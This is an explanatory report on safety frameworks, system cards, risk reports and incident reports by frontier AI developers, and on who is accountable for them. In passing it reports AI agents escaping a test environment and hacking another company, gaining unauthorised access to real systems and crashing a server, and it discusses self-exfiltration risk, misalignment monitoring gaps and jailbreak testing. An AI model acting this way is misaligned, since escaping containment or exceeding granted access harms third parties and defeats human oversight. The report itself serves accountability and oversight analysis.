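# Safety reporting by frontier AI developers: who is accountable and for what

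## The documents, the people involved and the meaning of accountability

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though each law that applies to them defines the category differently. These companies publish documents about how dangerous their models could be, how they tested them and what they do to limit the danger. The documents mostly cover severe dangers, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems without being instructed to. Developers began this reporting voluntarily, but California and the European Union have since made parts of it compulsory. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that the company had misled the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered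 the public by building AI* (2026).

### Four kinds of document

| Document | Who writes it | When it appears | What it contains | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer, with approval from executives or the board | Ahead of the models it governs, with revisions every year or more often | Dangerous capabilities to test for, and what the developer will do on finding them | Yes |
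| System card | The developer, often with results from outside evaluators | With a new model | Tests, risks and safeguards for that model | Yes, though developers may leave out sensitive details |
| Risk report | The developer's own specialists | Periodically | An argument about how much risk remains | Yes, with redactions |
| Incident report | The developer, and sometimes outside investigators as well | After something has gone wrong | What happened, why, and what the developer has changed | Sometimes; some go only to a government office |

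A safety framework is a set of conditional promises. The developer names a dangerous ability, sets a level of it (a capability threshold) and states which safeguards it will have in place once a model reaches that level. Safeguards can include filters on what users can ask and tighter security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI, for instance, sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools they could have used in 2021. That wording comes from a compilation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Only nine of the twelve published frameworks have capability thresholds, according to the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

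System cards describe particular models. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, Anthropic reported tests tied to its framework, tests of hacking skill, an assessment of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) and an assessment of the model's welfare. After publication, Anthropic corrected a part of the card that had relied on an outdated version of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group.

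Anthropic also wrote a separate risk report on the same model, Mythos Preview, which addresses a different question. In it, Anthropic assessed whether the model might act on its own in ways that contribute to serious harm later, and examined how this could happen, such as by the model copying itself out of the company's control. A report like this uses test results as evidence for a judgement about the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

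Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, sets the rules for these reports. In-house specialists draft the report, colleagues look for weak points in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. A new report appears every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model. It covers every model the public can use, plus internal models that Anthropic judges to be significantly riskier than those in earlier reports. It must also explain whether the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic may redact trade secrets and hazardous details, but promises to acknowledge each redaction.

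Incident reports have the least settled form. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) recounts how OpenAI responded after one of its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI made a first announcement on 21 July and later published a technical report alongside independent ones. SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, also requires them to report a defined list of "critical safety incidents" to the state.

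### One release in sequence

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 illustrates the order in which the documents come. Version 3.3 of the company's framework took effect on 26 May 2026, according to Anthropic's list of versions. In June the company released the model in two configurations, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and published one system card for both. Anthropic described Fable 5 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners.

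On 8 July, version 3.4 of the framework replaced version 3.3. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The risk report followed in August and described the situation as of 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's most capable model at that time was the unreleased "Model 2", which the company rated slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The risk report therefore included a model that the June card could not have covered.

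In the card for its next release, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to its greater uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures" and cited the August report. Someone who had read only the June card would have missed both the incidents and the new estimate.

Timing is a weak spot. Under the framework, the information in a risk report may be up to 30 days old, and Anthropic does not promise to cover later developments completely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi remarked that this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier, but seemed like quite a while at the pace of 2026.

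### From voluntary practice to law

The system card developed from the much shorter model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a one- or two-page record of who built it, what it was for, and how well it performed for different groups of people. The proposal responded to problems with systems like commercial face recognition, which companies had put into use before anyone found that it made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women.

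Some of the later arguments about accountability already appear in that paper. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to pursue remedies. They wanted the developer's name on the card partly so that readers could infer conflicts of interest. They also accepted that companies would keep proprietary training techniques private.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a much longer document that covered dangerous uses of the model as well as its errors and biases. The first safety frameworks appeared the same year. METR had introduced the concept, and Anthropic published the first version of its framework on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* states that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

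Governments then asked the rest of the industry to follow. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called this a world first. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a framework with the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below them. There was already reason to doubt that voluntary commitments would be enough. Four developers had agreed at an earlier summit to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release, but three had yet to do so, according to a Politico report from the previous month cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

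Compliance with the Seoul promise was partial. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By March 2025, after the publication deadline, METR counted twelve published frameworks, plus similar documents from firms such as IBM and Samsung. Its count of published frameworks was still twelve in December.

Some of the pressure for law came from a developer. In Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published in July of that year, the company proposed that the largest developers should have a legal duty to publish a framework and system cards, and that lying about compliance with the framework should be unlawful. One reason it gave was that a company could otherwise withdraw its disclosures as models became more powerful. This is a fair description of the weakness of everything before 2025, and it is worth something that a company with a voluntary framework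 of its own said so. (Anthropic also argued against prescriptive rules, so the proposal was for the kind of law it could most easily live with.)

California passed SB 53 in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls SB 53 the first law in the United States to regulate frontier developers. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. It also requires a transparency report, which has much the same function as a system card, when a developer deploys a new model. In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act send the EU AI Office a confidential Model Report.

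The voluntary documents remained in use after the laws came in. Anthropic still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements. The Mythos Preview card reports tests under both. A single document can therefore mix statements the law requires with statements the company chose to make, and readers cannot always tell them apart.

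### Who takes part

The developer's research and engineering teams do much of the work, including running the tests, writing up the results and building the safeguards. Executives decide whether to release a model, and boards mostly hear about it afterwards. At Anthropic, for example, executives approve a risk report, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that elects some of the company's directors. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' models are risky anyway.

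Outside evaluators test models or review the developer's tests, with or without pay. Contractors supply labour and tools, such as hired testers or the closed computer environments used to test models. Cloud partners provide the computers that models run on and often sell access to the models.

Developers answer to regulators such as the EU AI Office and to the attorneys general of the American states, who are the states' chief legal officers and can sue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought the case against OpenAI. Watchdog groups and independent writers compare what developers publish with what they promised. They cannot compel a company to answer, but they can report discrepancies to those who can.

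The same organisation can have several of these roles. METR came up with the idea of safety frameworks and catalogues existing ones. It tested the models in Anthropic's September card, and Anthropic planned to have it review the July incidents independently. This doesn't show that METR's judgement is unsound, but "independent" has to be read with some care when so few organisations can do the work.

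### What accountability means

In political speech, "accountability" usually means a praiseworthy quality. Bonta used it this way when he said that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of "safety and accountability". Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can hold an actor to account. The second sense is more useful for judging safety reports because one can check whether such an arrangement exists.

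In 2007, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a board, court, regulator or single journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. At the time, critics of the European Union complained of "accountability deficits" but had no agreed way to detect one.

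Some scholars think accountability requires only reporting, justifying and debating, but Bovens argues that without possible consequences an actor is merely handing out information. In his view, the consequences do not have to occur, can be as informal as bad publicity, and can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an audit office that exposes waste usually cannot punish anyone, but parliament can act on its findings.

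A voluntary system card can meet the obligation part of this definition, since Bovens allows an actor to impose the duty on itself, as with a voluntary audit. But Bovens also requires an explanation to a specific forum that can ask questions and judge the answers, and a card on a website is addressed to everyone. Publication alone therefore does not create an accountability relationship, though one may arise if a journalist or a regulator questions the company about the card. Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, while a safety framework is a promise about the future, but the framework gives a forum a standard for judging what the company later does.

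Accountability is easy to confuse with transparency and responsibility, and the Hugging Face attack helps to show the differences. OpenAI was being transparent when it published its announcement and technical report, but publishing them gave readers no right to an answer. Responsibility is about whose duty or choice lay behind the event. Bonta's office says OpenAI was responsible because it chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment. An engineer who set up that environment might also bear some responsibility, even if nobody ever asks them to explain what they did.

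Attorney General Bonta can hold OpenAI accountable by questioning the company about its conduct and seeking penalties for it. OpenAI says it has been sharing information with his office, and complains that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. Legal liability is narrower than accountability, since a court would have to find that OpenAI broke a particular law. Bonta alleges that the company created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. Accountability and liability can also exist separately, since a board can dismiss an executive whose conduct was lawful, and a company can pay to settle a claim without explaining its conduct.

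## What a safety report commits its developer to

A safety report mixes several kinds of statement, which commit the developer in different ways. It includes test results, which can be false, and promises, which cannot be false when made but which the developer can later break. Other sentences mainly leave the developer free to change its mind.

### Five kinds of statement

| Kind of statement | False or broken if | Who could find out |
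|---|---|---|
| Report of a past test | The developer ran the test differently, or got a different result | Staff with the test records; outside evaluators who can repeat the test |
| Judgement that a model has or has not reached a threshold | The model's real abilities lie on the other side of the line | Outside evaluators with deep access; sometimes only the first person to misuse the model |
| Description of a safeguard in use | The safeguard is missing, or narrower than the description | The engineers who run it; testers who probe for gaps |
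| Conditional promise | The condition arises and the developer does not act | Insiders, and outsiders if the events become public |
| Reservation, such as a right to amend | Almost nothing, unless it has conditions of its own | Anyone who compares successive versions |

OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, contain all five.

A test report can overstate a model's improvement even when its figures are accurate, though it looks like the easiest kind of report to check. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described a test of whether attackers could trick the model into helping with hacking. It reported that "Astra refuses 91.5% of requests", against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, explained that the company had used other AI models to write prompts that would get past its earlier models.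 OpenAI therefore expected those models to score badly, so the gap between the two scores may overstate Astra's improvement. The 91.5% itself is more credible because half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the test. It recorded the correction in a change log at the top of the card.

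Threshold judgements are harder to refute, because OpenAI words its thresholds in prose and no single score determines whether a model meets one. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". For its automated tests, the company picks "indicative thresholds", which are scores that suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, then weighs all the evidence. One surprising score therefore gives an outsider a reason to doubt the judgement but doesn't disprove it.

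Descriptions of safeguards can be wrong in the details. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short public summary released on launch day, claimed that the company had added misalignment monitoring to "all tool-using inference" in Astra's external deployment. This means that an automatic system checks for unauthorised behaviour whenever the model uses tools for outside customers. The much longer card lists exceptions. OpenAI does not apply the monitoring in the Chat Completions API, one of its interfaces for software developers, because the model cannot reason and use tools there at the same time. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation. It also runs alongside the model's work, so harm can occur before it intervenes. If a customer can use the Chat Completions API to have Astra use tools without reasoning, "all" is too strong.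 Readers can raise this question only because OpenAI published both documents.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post published on 18 August, contains an unusually precise conditional promise. When the company's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, "those teams are expected to pause the activity". Only insiders can see whether the teams do so. The word "expected" also puts the duty on the staff, so if a team let a flagged run continue, OpenAI could still say that it had expected otherwise. OpenAI also admitted in the post that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

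Reservations in a safety report make it harder to hold the developer to its other statements. OpenAI wrote of its new tests for the most dangerous biological abilities, "We expect to make changes to the methodology and thresholds". That is reasonable for new tests, but it also means that if a later model scores above the current threshold, OpenAI can raise the threshold and point out that it gave warning.

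A developer can break a reservation that has conditions of its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it may make the change only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival and acknowledge the change publicly, so lowering its safeguards quietly would break the clause.

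### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

The Astra release shows how these statements work together. Under its framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

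A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and develop working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that a system's makers do not yet know about. It must do this without human intervention, at all levels of severity, in many "hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. "Hardened" means that the defenders have put serious effort into security, but OpenAI gives no measure of how much.

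OpenAI has promised that if a model reaches the Critical level, it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, and started monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Because of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. On 18 August it said that its largest planned run was still on hold, although smaller-scale training had continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that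 Astra was Critical.

That judgement rested partly on benchmarks and partly on expert trials. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI warned that the score could be too high because some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different published one. OpenAI so built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws during that test.

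The expert trials are more relevant to the definition. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some standard tools and a goal. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the released product's protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, it took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

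An outside result fits less neatly. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, reported that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its attacks used zero-days in browsers and mobile phones. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results can both be right if the testers drew the line for "hardened" in different places, and the wording of the threshold does not settle who drew it correctly. OpenAI chose the reading that placed more duties on itself. (A Critical rating is also good publicity for a model's abilities, so the choice was not purely a sacrifice.)

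OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got it first, and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would follow within days. The strongest cyber features went to a small group of testers, and OpenAI planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders.

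OpenAI reports that under this restriction, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw can be exploited. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92%. Even with that access, it fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a broader test of advanced cyber work. Anyone with an ordinary account can at least try asking for a proof-of-concept exploit, so this part of the release is easier to check from outside than most.

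It is much harder to establish whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. The company stopped some work on Astra and continued the rest under tighter controls. That is consistent with the framework if the controls met a Critical standard that OpenAI had already specified, but the framework does not require OpenAI to publish such a standard before continuing. The answer also depends on when the duty began. OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical on 7 August and said so firmly on 1 September, but the framework does not specify when it must "halt further development". A separate rule in the framework applies from the suspicion onwards and requires extra safeguards during development for any model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical.

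The expected update to the framework was also late, or at least not visible. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August. It announced Astra's rating two weeks later without mentioning a new version. But OpenAI had only "expected" to update the framework first, so a late update would be a missed forecast rather than a broken promise. The later section on California's law considers whether OpenAI breached its framework in other ways.

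OpenAI made another judgement in releasing Astra, writing that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the framework's test for release. This judgement is based on an internal Safeguards Report, which the public sees only as a summary without the details that could help attackers. The test has no numerical threshold, and a 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that it was very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. The critique was about the High level, but the same wording applies to the Critical level. An outsider who thinks Astra's safeguards are too weak can argue that OpenAI judged badly, but couldn't prove the statement false unless something close to a catastrophe happened.

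### "Reached" and "not reached"

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, Anthropic judges that the model has reached one threshold for biological and chemical weapons but not the next. These two judgements need different evidence. One convincing demonstration can show that a model has a dangerous ability, as Astra's browser attack did, but no number of failed attempts can show that it lacks one, because another tester might try harder or have better tools.

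What a safety report commits its developer to depends heavily on where the higher threshold falls. In the version of Anthropic's framework that METR compiled in December 2025, the lower threshold covered significant help to people with basic technical training, and the upper one covered substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. A developer that places a model between two such thresholds is telling readers that the model needs safeguards against amateurs but does not yet require the stronger measures for the higher level.

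OpenAI's card for Astra contains the same combination in biology. OpenAI rated Astra High because it passed the indicative thresholds on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI called this rating a precaution, partly because two of those tests may have become too easy to tell models apart. It judged that Astra did not reach the Critical level after four tests of skills such as predicting how well a virus would enter cells. Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on all four. On the cell-entry test, the best version scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75.

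OpenAI chose the 0.75 itself, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and called the figure preliminary, so the margin may be less comfortable than it looks. The tests also measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability, because OpenAI did not want a model to design a real pathogen. OpenAI states in the card that its evaluations give a lower bound on what a model could do. Somebody with the data could verify the claim that Astra did not pass these four tests. The claim that Astra is not Critical in biology also depends on an inference from the test results to what Astra could do in the real world, and that inference could be wrong even if OpenAI ran every test properly.

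### How much the frameworks promise

Astra and Opus 5.5 come from companies with comparatively detailed rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit, to find out how much such frameworks commit developers to across the industry. The study was done at SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI developers manage risk.

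The researchers scored companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped under four headings. Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers recorded a score, the passages behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that thinks a score is unfair can dispute the specific evidence or reasoning behind it.

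Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The researchers call this the "peer ceiling".

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
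| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The 54% ceiling is the most useful number in the study because it counters the objection that the standard is unrealistic. At least one company had already written down each of the practices included in it. Governance has the widest gap, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries without solving new scientific problems. Even so, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero.

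Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. Stelling and colleagues found the conditional promises similarly vague. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", which makes the promises hard to break. The researchers concluded that the frameworks work better for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

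The study scores whether a commitment appears in the text, so a company could score well and ignore its own rules, or have good practices that it never wrote down. Anthropic's 34% therefore measures its written commitments, not how safe it is. The researchers acknowledge that what a company writes can differ from what it does, and that scoring involved subjective judgement. They took their benchmark from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, so the group was judging the industry by its own idea of good practice. Other organisations rate developers differently. But anyone can check the vague phrases in the companies' documents, whatever weight each criterion deserves.

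The scores also describe the frameworks of 2025, and at least two companies have changed their rules since. Anthropic, which received the highest score, was using version 2.2 when the study appeared. It adopted version 3.0 in February 2026 and made further revisions through July, so its rules now look quite different. OpenAI was still revising its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, and OpenAI (2026) had by then published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new laws.

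### How developers withdraw promises

A developer can cancel most promises in a framework by publishing a new version. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. They argued that outsiders struggle to tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

OpenAI provided an example in April 2025, when it revised its framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the new framework, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. Fortune's summary of that last point is a little harsher than the framework's text, which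 attaches the conditions described earlier to the clause about rivals. In its change log, OpenAI explained that it was dropping the terms "low" and "medium" because those levels had played no practical part in its work. That explains the change in labels, but not why OpenAI removed the limit, which anyone who had relied on it would want to know.

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The previous December, METR had counted Anthropic among the eight companies whose frameworks set conditions for halting development. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

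Anthropic argued mainly that if a careful developer stops while its competitors carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It also argued that one company alone could not achieve some of the safeguards it had promised for more capable models, especially security that would keep out the best-resourced state hackers. It offered regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals in place of the pause.

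Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time magazine that the change was understandable, but worried that losing fixed points at which development had to stop could let danger build up gradually, with no single moment to prompt alarm. Stelling and colleagues had already raised a related objection to frameworks that measure risk against competitors. If each company adjusts to what the others are doing, standards can fall across the industry while every company can truthfully say that it is no worse than the rest.

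The exception for competition also removes the promise to pause when it would be hardest to keep. Pausing is easier for a company with a long lead than for one in a close race, which would give up customers and influence. Outsiders therefore have most reason to want a commitment in advance when the race is close. If Anthropic is right, a lone pause would do little good in that situation, but the new promise is still weaker than the old one. It is also harder to check, because outsiders would need to know how far ahead Anthropic believes it is as well as how good its safeguards are.

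Withdrawing a promise openly still has some merit. If Anthropic no longer intended to pause in a close race, leaving the pledge in place would have misled everyone who relied on it. Changing the text gave critics a specific change to object to. Anthropic also keeps a public list of versions, so readers can check which promise applied on a given date.

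## Who inside the company answers for a report

When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, it presented the rating as the view of the whole company. But particular people chose the tests, interpreted the results and accepted the remaining risk. They have different powers, and outsiders can see only some of them.

### How a decision moves through OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the staff who run automated tests on a model before release compile the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how others interpret the scores. The report then goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for deeper research.

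The group also receives a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, a more limited release or stronger safeguards, or ask for more testing.

But the group only makes recommendations. The framework gives every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for renewable one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. Leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". These arrangements are ordinary for an advisory body, but they make the group dependent on the person it advises.

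The company leader who decides whether safeguards are sufficient also has to find the money and computing power for them. Safeguards can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

The board's Safety and Security Committee is above the chief executive. It can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Under the framework, the committee is to have "visibility into processes", but staff do not have to bring it every decision before release.

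OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a more elaborate process. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This is weaker than the 2025 framework, which makes the group responsible for judging safeguards. The difference could be loose wording in a blog post, or the group may now see fewer decisions.

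Some important decisions fall outside this route. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review by staff at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, describes the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed cybersecurity evaluations three days later. These were operational decisions about unreleased models, while the framework's decision process is designed mainly for deployment.

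### Who decides at the other companies

| Company | Who prepares or assesses the case | Who gives final approval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Test staff compile the evidence; the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation | The chief executive or a designee |
| Anthropic | Specialists draft the risk report; colleagues look for weak points | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
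| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Company staff prepare a response plan | Corporate councils, including the AGI Safety Council |
| Meta, 2025 framework | Internal and outside researchers contribute to the assessment | Senior decision-makers, with no office named |

Anthropic differs from OpenAI in requiring two officers to approve a risk report, which its board normally sees only afterwards.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework spreads the power among committees. When a model reached an early-warning threshold, the company would draw up a response plan for approval by bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Readers can't tell from this wording which council would approve a particular plan. Meta's framework from the same month was even vaguer.

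An outsider who wanted to question the person responsible for a report would know which office to contact at OpenAI or Anthropic. At Google DeepMind there would be three candidates, and at Meta the outsider would first have to find out who makes the decisions.

### What readers learn about authorship and dissent

OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each kind of dangerous ability it tracks, its reasons for releasing the model and any other decisive context. This list omits who wrote the analysis, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether anyone disagreed and who approved the release.

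OpenAI keeps much of this information internally. It commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. OpenAI could therefore tell the public whether the chief executive followed the group's advice without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Currently, it could meet its publication promise with much the same report whether the group unanimously backed a release or the chief executive overruled it.

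Companies have decent reasons not to publish names. Staff could face harassment, and someone who expects to see their objection in the press might soften it or keep quiet. But a company could still report how many reviewers dissented and summarise why, without naming them. Anthropic came closer to this in 2025, when it published a written review by its internal stress-testing team alongside a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

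The company's name on a report does little to reveal a conflict between a safety team and the executive who wants to launch the model, even though Mitchell and colleagues hoped it would help expose conflicts of interest.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU Code of Practice. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. Seven offices or groups, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, can propose changes to the framework, but the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", which may not mean that either body has to approve them.

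This newer document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on releases. Not For Private Gain objected that the newer document does not itself make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards. The objection matters because OpenAI designated the newer document as its framework under California law. It is unclear whether a reference to the appendix makes those internal duties legally binding.

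### The 2025 agreement with California

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The nonprofit kept control, including the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets in the state, agreed not to object to the restructuring, subject to conditions.

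Several of those conditions concern safety decisions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. The nonprofit and the corporation must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security, and must send the attorney general a copy. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. In Astra's case, the committee could therefore have refused a release that the chief executive and the Safety Advisory Group considered safe enough.

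Other terms of the agreement are meant to keep commercial pressure out of these decisions. In safety and security decisions, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair can attend all the corporation's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. Within a year, at least one more nonprofit director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a matching condition in Delaware, where the attorney general reviewed the same transaction.

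Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quoted Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, who thought the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee. However, the deal does less to ensure that the committee uses its powers than to guarantee that it has them. It does not require the committee to examine every release, or to publish its reasons when it approves or blocks one. OpenAI must publish an annual report on progress towards its mission, but that report may fall well short of explaining particular safety decisions.

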